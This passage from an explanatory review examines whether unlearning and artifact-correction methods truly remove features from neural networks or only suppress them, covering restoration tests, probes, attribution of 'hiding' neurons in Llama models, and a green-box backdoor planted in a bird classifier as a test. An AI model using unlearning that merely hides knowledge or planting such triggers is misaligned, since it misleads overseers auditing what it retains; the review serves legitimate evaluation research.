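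Testing with a single flexible probe is also not enough to show that a concept is gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its erased representations with several kinds of probe. On one dataset, a small neural network recovered the erased concept with 52.9% accuracy, while a method that looks up the most similar examples reached 57.3%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 50.1% of the time.

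A failed bias restoration is even weaker evidence of removal than a failed probe. Samanta and colleagues added a second, trainable layer between a fixed encoder and the readout. After suppression, restoring B's bias gave an AUROC of only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before. The encoder's output still contained B, since the encoder was fixed. Restoration failed because the trainable layer had changed and the old bias no longer fitted it.

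### Why training the other outputs weakens B

To test whether the penalty on B's output shrank B's column, Samanta and colleagues took the 30 networks they had silenced with a fixed encoder, let the encoder train, and split the loss into parts. In one run, they trained only the other 15 outputs. In another, they did the same but set B to zero in every input. In a third, they trained only B's output, with its penalty.

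| Further training | Length of B's column | Linear probe AUROC | Tree probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other outputs, B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

The penalty on B had little effect on the encoder. Ordinary training on everything else nearly eliminated B's contribution, but only if B occurred in the inputs. When B was always zero, its column could not change. The linear probe's score still fell somewhat in that run, because the other features' columns changed and interfered more with B.

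B disturbs the other outputs. Suppose A's readout has a weight of 5 along the shared line and no bias. If A has strength 0.8 and B has strength 0.5, A's output is 5 × (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3, far below the correct 0.8. If B's column shrinks to 0.0023, A's output rises to 0.79.

Samanta and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let *v* be B's column, *ξ* the difference between B's strength and its average, and σ² the variance of B's strength. Let *r* stand for the other features, and suppose that the network predicts them as *f*₀(*r*) + *C*(*r*)*vξ*. Here *f*₀(*r*) is the prediction when B is at its average, and *C*(*r*) describes how a disturbance of the hidden values affects the other outputs. If B is independent of *r*, the expected error on the other outputs is

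*L*(*v*) = *L*(0) + (σ²/16) *v*ᵀ*Hv*,

where *H* is the average of *C*(*r*)ᵀ*C*(*r*). To see why, expand the squared error. The term that mixes *ξ* with the ordinary prediction error averages to zero, because *ξ* averages to zero whatever the other features are. What is left is the squared disturbance, which can only add to the error. Halving *v* cuts this cost to a quarter, and gradient descent in very small steps shrinks *v* exponentially:

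*v*(*t*) = exp(−2σ²*Ht*/16) *v*(0).

Any part of *v* that doesn't affect the other outputs (*Hv* = 0) doesn't increase the loss, so it stays. This network has little room for such a part because 15 outputs depend on only four hidden values. A wide network might have plenty.

The theorem holds *f*₀ and *C* fixed, while real training changes all weights together. With ReLU outputs, it also requires that B doesn't affect which outputs are cut off at zero. The theorem therefore explains only the direction of the pressure, and the experiment shows that the pressure is strong enough in practice. Independence is the condition most likely to fail elsewhere. An artifact such as the band-aid helps predict the label, so ordinary training on the skin collection would favor keeping it.

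### How far the results carry over

The paper is a preprint about a very small network whose features are known because Samanta and colleagues generated the data. The bias experiment also needs a value saved before suppression, which a developer would have but an outsider with only the final model would not. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning works the same way in large language models, and they tested no language model other than the 32-token transformer.

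Other work does find a gap between silencing and forgetting in different networks. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they still represented a deleted expression in the same way as its permitted equivalents. Luo and colleagues saw a similar order in a transformer trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its representation of French deteriorated only after about 100.

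They attribute the eventual loss to random noise that accumulates over many updates, not to interference. When they changed the learning rate, the time until the representation deteriorated scaled with the inverse square of the rate, as expected if noise were the cause, whereas the time until the output changed scaled with the inverse of the rate. The two explanations are compatible because the deleted rules never appeared in the later training data, much as B never appeared in the run that left its column intact. If the same holds in larger models, continued training on data without the unwanted feature would put little direct pressure on its representation.

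Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied another kind of network whose knowledge is visible in its weights. Their two-layer networks detect logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being true, and the first layer's weights show which clauses a network has learned. They used gradient ascent to make the networks miss one clause while still detecting the others. The average cosine distance between the old and new clause weights was at most 0.002, where 0 means identical directions and 1 means perpendicular ones. They had chosen the settings to protect the other clauses, which probably favours small changes. When they instead trained a second network to imitate the first on data without the clause, the distance was about 1.

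## Image classifiers corrected for a known artifact

Researchers test corrections to an ordinary image classifier by its outputs, because they can't look up how much an artifact contributes to the hidden values the way Samanta and colleagues could in their autoencoder. They add an artifact to the training images, or find one already there, and train a classifier that relies on it. They then correct the classifier and test it on images in which the artifact points to the wrong answer.

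### Accuracy by group

The usual measures group the test images by label and artifact. With two labels and an artifact that is either present or absent, there are four groups. Average-group accuracy is the mean of the four accuracies, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used both measures to compare five corrections. Each image in their simplest dataset, Squares, shows a small square on a plain background. The task is to tell dark squares from bright ones, but in 98% of the training images the brightness of the background also indicates the answer. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 98% of such images, with an average-group accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Their trained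 classifier came close to this, scoring 97.5% on validation images with the same imbalance. On test images with four equal groups, its average-group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%.

Accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to whether a correction worked, because the artifact helps the network classify those images. Anders and colleagues point out that a successful correction should therefore lower this accuracy, as should a correction that merely impairs the network.

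Sometimes the most important group has no images in it. The skin collection, for example, has no images of melanoma next to a band-aid, so a tester has to make such images or imitate them. Bareeva and colleagues made test images for another artifact in the collection, bright reflections of a lamp, by pasting a reflection onto every test image. Anders and colleagues often imitated the artifact instead, by adding the CAV to the activations of clean images. This test is partly circular because it adds the same direction that the correction is meant to neutralise, so a correction can pass even if the direction doesn't represent the artifact.

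This seems to have happened with one of Anders and colleagues' ImageNet artifacts, a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas (small wind instruments). When they added the CAV, the corrected network did far better than an uncorrected one. But heatmaps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output, showed that the correction had failed to reduce the network's reliance on the whole pattern. They suspect that the CAV had not captured the pattern properly.

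### What each correction leaves in place

Anders and colleagues call their mask projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), and it leaves all learned weights unchanged. Bareeva and colleagues' Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC) applies a mask only under a condition based on the predicted class or an artifact detector. The network first processes the image normally, and if the condition is met, the later layers run again with the mask. For all other images, the original prediction is used, so an artifact that doesn't trigger the condition has its full effect.

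Pruning deletes units from the network, so unlike a mask, it discards stored weights. Bareeva and colleagues list a pruning method by Linhardt, Müller and Montavon among the edits a developer can make after training, but neither they nor Delzer and Bender tested it. Its effect depends on how the network encodes the artifact. If the units that respond to band-aids also respond to skin colour, the developer must either delete them and damage a valid feature or keep them and leave the network able to use the artifact.

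Another approach retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset with equally many images from every group. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this method as deep feature reweighting (DFR). It rests on the assumption that the network has learned the valid features alongside the artifact and merely gives the artifact too much weight.

Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues developed, continues training with a penalty on sensitivity to the artifact. Let *a* be a layer's activations, *f*(*a*) the vector of class scores that the later layers compute from them, and *v* the CAV. The loss is

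*L* = *L*_CE + *λ*(∇ₐ[*m* · *f*(*a*)] · *v*)².

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The gradient in the second term measures how fast the scores change as the activations move along *v*. The weights *m* let the developer correct some classes and not others, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier worked example, the readout had a weight of 2 on the band-aid activation, which would add 4*λ* to the loss, so training would push this weight towards zero. With a strong penalty, a linear readout stops responding to *v*, as it does after the mask has been folded into it, but here the other weights can adapt at the same time. The penalty applies only to the readout's response to the artifact signal, not to the amount of that signal in the network. It also applies only at the activations of the training images, so a nonlinear readout could still respond to the artifact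 at other activations.

In Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), Anders and colleagues continued training the network with the artifact present in every class. They first tested it on handwritten digits, with a colour added to a fifth of the training images of one class. When every test digit had that colour, the accuracy of some classifiers fell to as low as 10%. After further training with the colour spread over all classes, accuracy was about 99%, almost as high on coloured digits as on ordinary ones. The results on photographs were mixed. When they pasted a jigsaw pattern onto every test image, the corrected network recovered to about 50% accuracy, while the comparison network's accuracy collapsed. For a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, the correction made little difference, but the watermark had hardly affected the uncorrected network.

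Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds new images to the training data. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose a classifier uses a watermark to recognise smiling faces. Given an unsmiling face, the generator may make the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the image to the training data with the label "not smiling". This gives the classifier more examples of unsmiling faces with a watermark, a group that was almost empty. If the generator adds a real smile instead, CFKD discards the image. The method needs no group labels and, according to Delzer and Bender, works even if a group has no images.

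### How well the artifact direction fits

All the ClArC methods that work inside the network depend on the CAV. Anders and colleagues took it from the weights of a linear classifier, but these weights can point in a different direction from the change that the artifact causes. Suppose a band-aid raises one activation and leaves another unchanged, and both contain nearly the same background noise. The best linear classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). The band-aid moves activations along (1, 0), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.71.

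A pattern CAV avoids this problem. It is the covariance between the activations and the artifact label, divided by the variance of the label. For a 0/1 label, this equals the difference between the average activations with and without the artifact. It is therefore parallel to *δ*, the direction a linear edit must remove so that no linear probe can detect the artifact. Developers usually compute a pattern CAV from images of a single class, so it is parallel to *δ* only for that class, and exactly parallel only on the images used.

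Bareeva and colleagues measured how closely classifier-based CAVs and pattern CAVs match the change in activations that an artifact causes. They added the artifact to clean images, recorded how each image's activations changed, and averaged the cosine between that change and the CAV. One artifact was a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds. With ordinary training images, the average cosine was 0.042 for the classifier-based CAV and 0.563 for the pattern CAV. With matched pairs of images that differed only in the box, the values rose to 0.101 and 0.824. For the reflections in the skin images, all four values lay between 0.328 and 0.617, and pattern CAVs again did better.

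These cosines limit how much a mask can remove. As before, if a change has cosine *c* with the CAV, projection leaves √(1 − *c*²) of its length, which is 57% at 0.824 and 99.9% at 0.042. Not all of the remainder represents the artifact, because the green box also covers other things, such as the bird's beak. But even the best CAV in the study leaves a considerable difference between images with and without the box, and later layers could use that difference.

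The same calculation explains why Delzer and Bender advise developers training a network with a mask inside it to update only the layers after the mask. If the earlier layers also change, they may encode the artifact in a new direction, while the mask continues to remove the old one.

### Damage to clean images

A mask is harmless to clean images only if those images hardly vary along *v*, but Bareeva and colleagues found that they vary a lot. Pale skin and white patches activated the direction for reflections, although both may matter for the diagnosis. In a network trained on two kinds of bird, clean images of one kind activated the direction for the green box.

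The table shows their results for clean images from two datasets. They masked three artifacts in the skin images (band-aids, skin markings and reflections) and ten background objects in the bird images, which had ten classes. The R-ClArC columns show results for the version that requires both a suspect class and a detected artifact.

| Network | Skin, uncorrected | Skin, P-ClArC | Skin, R-ClArC | Birds, uncorrected | Birds, P-ClArC | Birds, R-ClArC |
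|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% |

Random guessing would get about 10% of the birds right, so masking all ten objects destroyed the classifiers.

A test that covers only images with the artifact can miss such damage. In another experiment, Bareeva and colleagues planted the green box as a backdoor by adding it to a third of the class 0 birds and relabelling those images as class 1. The uncorrected ResNet-18 correctly classified only 12.1% of the birds with a green box. With P-ClArC it correctly classified all of them, but its accuracy on birds without the box fell from 98.8% to 40.1%.

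The scores suggest that the network now classified every bird as class 0. If 40.1% of the clean birds belong to class 0, a network that always predicts class 0 has an F1 score (a balance of missed and false detections) of 2 × 0.401/1.401 = 0.572 for class 0 and zero for class 1. The average is 0.286, the reported value. The masked EfficientNet apparently gave every clean skin image the most common of the eight diagnoses, because the same calculation reproduces its accuracy of 51.5% and F1 score of 0.085.

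R-ClArC avoids most of this damage because it leaves most clean images unchanged. In the ResNet-18 with the backdoor, applying a mask only when a detector found the box gave 97.6% accuracy on clean bird images and 97.0% on bird images with the box. In the other two networks, neither kind of mask fixed the backdoor.

A conditional mask also fails when its condition misses the artifact. On skin images with pasted reflections, VGG16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction and 56.8% with P-ClArC. With R-ClArC, the conditional method, it was 47.7% when the condition relied on the predicted class and 27.6% when it relied on the detector.

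### Five corrections compared on 1,000 images

Delzer and Bender later found P-ClArC much less harmful. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. They made two versions of each dataset. In the first, the artifact agreed with the label in 98% of the images in each class, which left two rare groups of eight training images each. In the second, the artifact appeared in half of the images in one class, so there was only one rare group.

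The tasks besides Squares, with each artifact in parentheses, were to recognise smiling faces (a watermark whose opacity varied with the label), blond hair (gender), cancer in tissue samples from the Camelyon17 collection (the colour cast of each hospital's images) and the maturity of ovarian follicles (their size). Unlike the other datasets, the follicle dataset had 1,507 images and kept its natural imbalance.

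The table gives average-group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent, when the methods that need group labels had the correct ones.

| Task | Rare groups | Uncorrected | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 2 | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares | 1 | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
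| Smiling | 2 | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling | 1 | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair | 2 | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair | 1 | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Cancer | 2 | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
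| Cancer | 1 | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | natural | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

P-ClArC raised average-group accuracy in all nine cases, by between 0.9 and 27.5 points. Several differences may explain why it did so much better here than in the earlier experiments. Delzer and Bender continued training after inserting the mask, so the readout could adapt to it. They masked one artifact at a time and searched for the best layer and type of CAV. They did not test these differences separately. They left out R-ClArC, which they considered too recent.

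CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy in six cases and RR-ClArC in two. In the cancer task with one rare group, neither method improved the average, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. CFKD's lead calls for some caution because Delzer and Bender used a teacher network instead of a human expert. They had trained the teacher on data with equal groups, so CFKD drew on information from outside the biased dataset. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

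DFR helped little except on the two medical tasks. Delzer and Bender suggest that retraining the last layer may not be enough when the features are simple, since the network may separate them better in earlier layers. Their CFKD results are evidence against this explanation, because they retrained only the last layer in CFKD as well. On Squares with two rare groups, average-group accuracy with the same frozen layers was 52.1% after DFR and 94.5% after CFKD. The valid feature must therefore have been available to the last layer, and the two methods differed in their data.

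Their other explanation fits better. To keep the comparison fair, they gave DFR no new images, so it had to reuse 32 training images, eight from each group. In most cases the network had already memorised these images, and retraining on images it already classifies confidently changes almost nothing. The network started with mistakes to learn from only on the follicles, where its accuracy was 81.6% on 372 images. In earlier studies that reported good results with DFR, the rare groups had several hundred training images.

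They also tested group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which continues training with extra weight on the groups that the network gets wrong. Group DRO updates every layer, but its average-group accuracy across the nine cases was 71.3%, compared with 84.1% for CFKD, which updated only one layer. The share of the network that a method changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces reliance on the artifact.

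Small differences in the table mean little, partly because Delzer and Bender trained only one uncorrected network per dataset. Validation was also an unreliable way to choose settings. In every task except the follicles, each rare group had only two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even on the follicles, the P-ClArC version that did best in validation reached an average-group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images, while the same settings with a pattern CAV would have reached 81.1%.

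These results also depend on knowing which images contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by how the network arrived at its answers. They obtained no usable labels for blond hair. In the smiling task with two rare groups, only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there, as did 58% of those it assigned to the other. RR-ClArC's average-group accuracy in that task fell from 68.7% with correct labels to 57.0% with SpRAy's, while P-ClArC's fell only from 65.9% to 64.6%. On the follicles, RR-ClArC reached 68.8% with SpRAy labels, compared with 72.5% without any correction.

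### What group accuracy can show

An increase in group accuracy is good evidence that fewer of the network's answers depend on the artifact, at least on images like those in the test. If worst-group accuracy rises while accuracy on the other groups stays about the same, the correction has not simply made the network's answers more random or identical for every image.

A classifier's output can still depend on the artifact even when its answers are correct, because accuracy only measures whether a score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Suppose a positive score means "benign", and a clear melanoma scores −3 without a band-aid and −0.5 with one. Both answers are correct, but the band-aid has raised the score by 2.5, which might cause a less obvious melanoma to be misclassified. Comparing the scores of matched images with and without the artifact would reveal this effect.

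Heatmaps give some reason to suspect such leftover influence. In the bird network with the backdoor, the mask with the detector raised accuracy on images with the green box from 12.1% to 97.0%, but the share of the heatmap on the box dropped only from 28.6% to 18.0%. This is weak evidence, since a heatmap can assign importance to a region for other reasons.

Group accuracy also measures reliance only on the artifact that defines the groups. In one version of the cancer dataset, Delzer and Bender noticed a black bar across a few images, all of healthy tissue. SpRAy picked out these images instead of the colour cast they were looking for. A network could pass a test with groups defined by colour cast and still use the black bar to predict healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender could not check this because they had no labels for the bar.

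Group accuracy also cannot show whether the artifact is gone from the weights. On Squares with two rare groups, CFKD raised average-group accuracy by 43.4 points while changing only the last layer, so a probe on the earlier layers would predict background brightness as accurately as before.

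## Looking inside models that have been made to forget

Group accuracy measures how a corrected classifier answers, but finding out what its layers still represent requires examining the activations, which researchers do in three ways. In a restoration test, they change the activations and see whether the unwanted output returns. In attribution, they estimate how much each neuron raises or lowers an output. In probing, they train a classifier to read the feature from the activations, or try to draw it out with chosen questions. Most of this work is on unlearning, where the unwanted feature is a whole class of images or a set of facts.

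### Finding bird features with a sparse autoencoder

Jang and colleagues applied a restoration test to 12 unlearning methods. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and passes a list of 768 activations for each patch through 12 layers. They started with weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large version of ImageNet, and trained the network to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They then used each method to make it forget birds. In a second experiment, they used the ten classes of ImageNette and chose gas pumps as the class to forget.

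To restore birds, they first had to find out how the network represents them. A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's activations. It turns the activations *a* into a list of feature values *f*, only a few of which may differ from zero, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

*f* = TopK(*Ea* + *c*) and *â* = *Df*.

TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts *E*, *c* and *D* to bring *â* close to *a*. Each column of *D* is a direction in the layer's activations, so the autoencoder represents every patch as a sum of at most *K* directions. Because of this limit, many of the directions correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a texture or part of an object. Jang and colleagues set *K* to 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNette.

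Unlike a CAV, these directions come without labels, so Jang and colleagues had to pick out the ones for birds. They gave each feature a high score if it was active mostly on bird images and on most of those images, then kept the best 20 (40 for gas pumps). As a check, they removed these features from the original network. Accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 percentage points at the three layers they tested, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than 0.3 points.

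### Restoring the forgotten class

The test runs the same bird image through the original network and the unlearned one. Let *f*_orig and *f*_unl be the values of a bird feature in the two networks. Jang and colleagues replace *f*_unl with

*f̂* = *f*_unl + 10(*f*_orig − *f*_unl),

convert the features back into activations, and let the remaining layers of the unlearned network finish the classification. If accuracy on birds rises, they conclude that the method had only suppressed the class.

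The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for seven of the methods, in percent. The three values after restoration are for layers 8, 9 and 10.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for the forgotten class | 0.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 / 82.8 / 99.8 |
| Retraining from the pretrained checkpoint | 0.0 | 95.7 / 99.6 / 99.4 | 0.0 | 43.4 / 84.8 / 99.0 |
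| SalUn (updates selected weights) | 0.0 | 63.3 / 72.8 / 96.3 | 0.0 | 33.2 / 97.1 / 100.0 |
| SSD (shrinks selected weights) | 1.3 | 2.2 / 26.4 / 48.3 | 0.0 | 13.6 / 21.6 / 38.6 |
| Bad-T (imitates an incompetent network) | 9.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 / 7.4 / 1.2 |
| CF-K (fine-tunes the last layers) | 12.2 | 0.1 / 0.9 / 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.2 |
| EU-K (resets the last layers) | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

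On each dataset, eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% in at least one layer. These included retraining from the pretrained checkpoint, even though the retraining used no images of the forgotten class. Only EU-K stayed at 0% in every layer, which Jang and colleagues interpret as effective deletion. Results depended heavily on the layer. With random labels, gas pumps reached 4.3% at layer 8 but 99.8% at layer 10, so a failed restoration at one layer is weak evidence of failure at the next.

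### What restored accuracy measures

The formula uses information from the original network, before unlearning. The test adds more of a feature when the unlearned network computes less of it. Suppose a bird feature has the value 2 in the original network. If its value in the unlearned network is 0, the test raises it to 20. If it is 1.5, the test raises it to 6.5, and if it is still 2, the test leaves it unchanged.

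High restored accuracy may therefore show only that the later layers still respond to the feature. That refutes a claim that the readout no longer uses the feature, but it doesn't show that the unlearned network still detects birds. A network that had lost its bird detectors but kept its old readout could also answer "bird" once someone supplied the missing values.

To separate the two possibilities, a tester could amplify the unlearned network's own feature values and take nothing from the original:

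*f̂* = *βf*_unl.

Zero multiplied by *β* is still zero, so if accuracy on birds returned, the information about birds would have to come from the unlearned network. The tester would also need to amplify the same features on images without birds, because a network that always answers "bird" scores 100% on birds. Jang and colleagues report restored accuracy only for the forgotten class, and according to their code documentation, the test changes only images of that class. A negative result from this control would be weaker evidence, since TopK may set a faint bird feature to zero before the tester can amplify it.

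Jang and colleagues conclude that the retrained network inherited bird features from pretraining, which is plausible for a network trained on so many photographs. But the network presumably had to learn its output for "bird" from scratch, and retraining could only teach it to keep that output low on images of the other nine classes. Activations with greatly amplified features may not resemble any of those classes, so "bird" could get the highest score even if the network had no bird features. Amplifying 20 unrelated features by the same amount would show whether this happens, much as random directions served as a control in the shortcut test on celebrity portraits. Running the test on a network trained from random weights without birds would also help.

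The result for EU-K is equally hard to interpret. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposed the method, which freezes the earlier layers and retrains the last *k* layers from scratch on the retain set. The frozen layers respond to birds exactly as they did before. If the test changes one of these layers, the two networks have the same feature values there, so the formula adds nothing. If it changes a later layer, the layers after it were retrained without birds, so they were not trained to turn the old bird features into the answer "bird". Accuracy can stay at 0% in both cases, whatever the frozen layers still detect. How much they detect depends on *k*, which Jang and colleagues don't state.

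A negative restoration result therefore supports a claim only about the readout, at the layer and strength tested. It doesn't support a claim of deletion as Jang and colleagues define it, which is deletion from all layers. The skin classifier with the edited readout, for example, computes the band-aid signal just as the original does, so the test would add nothing to its activations and lead us to wrongly conclude that the signal was deleted. Comparing the activations directly would avoid that mistake. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar two networks' activations are at each layer. For the skin classifier, this measure would be at its maximum at every frozen layer.

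Jang and colleagues caution that other researchers have extracted features with sparse autoencoders even from networks with random weights, so finding a feature does not prove that a network has learned anything. In the original network, however, removing the bird features destroyed its ability to recognise birds, which partly answers this concern.

### Neurons that hide an answer

An unlearned model may also keep producing the evidence for an answer while other neurons cancel it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this in Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, after making it forget facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer as

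*A* = *h* · ∂*P*/∂*h*,

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *P* the probability of the correct answer. The derivative measures how fast *P* changes as *h* changes. A positive *A* means that the neuron's activation makes the answer more likely, and a negative *A* that it makes the answer less likely.

Positive influences should shrink if unlearning erases a fact, but stay the same while negative influences grow if it hides the fact. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible for this growth spurious unlearning neurons. For each neuron, they took the largest positive and the largest negative influence across the words of a question, and averaged the changes in these over all forgotten questions. They counted only decreases in positive influence and increases in negative influence, setting other changes to zero.

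For most of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. One of these methods was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Positive influence fell only in the model's last layers, while negative influence grew mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier words the model uses. They infer that the method cuts connections between words and leaves the knowledge in place.

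Genuine erasure could produce a similar pattern, however, because the measure depends on how confident the model is. For a choice between two answers, *P* = σ(*z*), where *z* is the score for the correct one, and so

*A* = *P*(1 − *P*) · *h* · ∂*z*/∂*h*.

The factor *P*(1 − *P*) is small for a confident model and largest at *P* = 0.5. Suppose two neurons with activation 1 contribute 4 and −1 to the score, for a total of 3 and *P* = 0.95. A developer could lower *P* to 0.5 by adding a third neuron that contributes −3, which hides the knowledge, or by reducing the first contribution from 4 to 1, which erases most of it. The influences would be as follows.

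| Model | First neuron | Second neuron | Added neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.18 | −0.05 | – |
| Knowledge hidden | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Knowledge mostly erased | 0.25 | −0.25 | – |

Positive and negative influence have both grown in the two unlearned models, and the method counts a rise in positive influence as no decrease. An auditor would therefore wrongly conclude that the second developer had hidden the knowledge. Measuring influence on the score *z* avoids the problem in this example, because the first neuron's influence drops from 4 to 1 and the second's stays at −1.

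This could matter for the actual results, because Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, the level of random guessing among three options, and the model's confidence had probably changed a lot by then. They were surprised to see positive influences grow along with negative ones under gradient difference, and attributed this to competition between neurons. A drop in confidence could also contribute. A more direct test for hiding would be to restore the suspected neurons' old activations and see whether the answer returns.

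### Training without new inhibitors

Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent hiding with a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss. Their method, SSIUU, minimises

*L*_GD + *λ* Σ (*A*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − *A*ᵢ,ₜ)²,

where *L*_GD is the loss for gradient difference and *t* counts the training steps. To save computation, they calculate the influence of each weight instead of each activation, and the sum covers the weights whose influence is currently negative. The penalty discourages these influences from changing, so training has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the positive ones. It compares each step only with the one before, however, so many small changes can still add up.

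With SSIUU, positive influence fell across many parts of the model, and negative influence grew much less than under gradient difference. This is unsurprising, since the training loss penalises changes in negative influence. The logit lens provides better evidence because it plays no part in the training. It applies the model's word embeddings to the activations of an intermediate layer to score possible words. Yang and colleagues used it to compare the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. After gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The activations still distinguished the two answers, and always picking the lower-scoring one would give the correct answer about 80% of the time. After SSIUU, the correct answer scored higher about half the time.

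SSIUU also damaged other knowledge less than gradient difference did. Accuracy on questions about other facts fell from 89.2% before unlearning to 84.7% after SSIUU and 81.0% after gradient difference. When Yang and colleagues retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten questions, accuracy on the other forgotten questions reached 48.1% after gradient difference but only 14.8% after SSIUU. Guessing would give about 33%. Together with the logit lens results, this suggests that SSIUU changes more than the attribution scores.

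A developer who finds strong new negative influence should therefore suspect hiding and confirm it by intervening on the neurons involved. Finding no such influence is only weak evidence of removal, because a neuron whose activation is zero has no influence by definition, even if its weights would help produce the answer to a differently worded question.

### Questions that rule out a false answer

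Sun and colleagues use "probing" to mean asking the model questions, and they don't examine its activations. They compared two methods of making Llama-3.1-8B forget two people at a time, in five separate runs. WHP⁺ trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted, which Sun and colleagues regard as obfuscation. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability.

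The DF-MCQ model refused 92.7% of open questions and the WHP⁺ model only 9.2%, but a model can refuse or answer wrongly even when it still has the fact. To test whether the knowledge was gone, Sun and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions with five options, and yes-or-no questions that named either the true answer or a false one. Because the DF-MCQ model usually refused, they told it that it had to answer yes or no.

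The table shows the results. The rates of "yes" for false answers assume that every incorrect response was a "yes".

| Measure | Original | WHP⁺ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy (guessing: 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Multiple-choice entropy (maximum: 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| "Yes" to the true answer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.6% |
| "Yes" to false answers from the WHP⁺ training passages | 30.4% | 100.0% | 58.1% |
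| "Yes" to other false answers | 47.7% | 100.0% | 65.5% |

The WHP⁺ model said "yes" to every yes-or-no question about the person, so those questions don't show what it remembers, even though it got every one right where the true answer was "yes". Its 36.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions is better evidence of leftover knowledge, since that is well above guessing. But this accuracy varied widely between runs. It fell from 100% to 18.2% for one pair of people and rose from 48.7% to 71.8% for another. Retained knowledge alone can't explain an increase, so part of the score must reflect something else the training changed.

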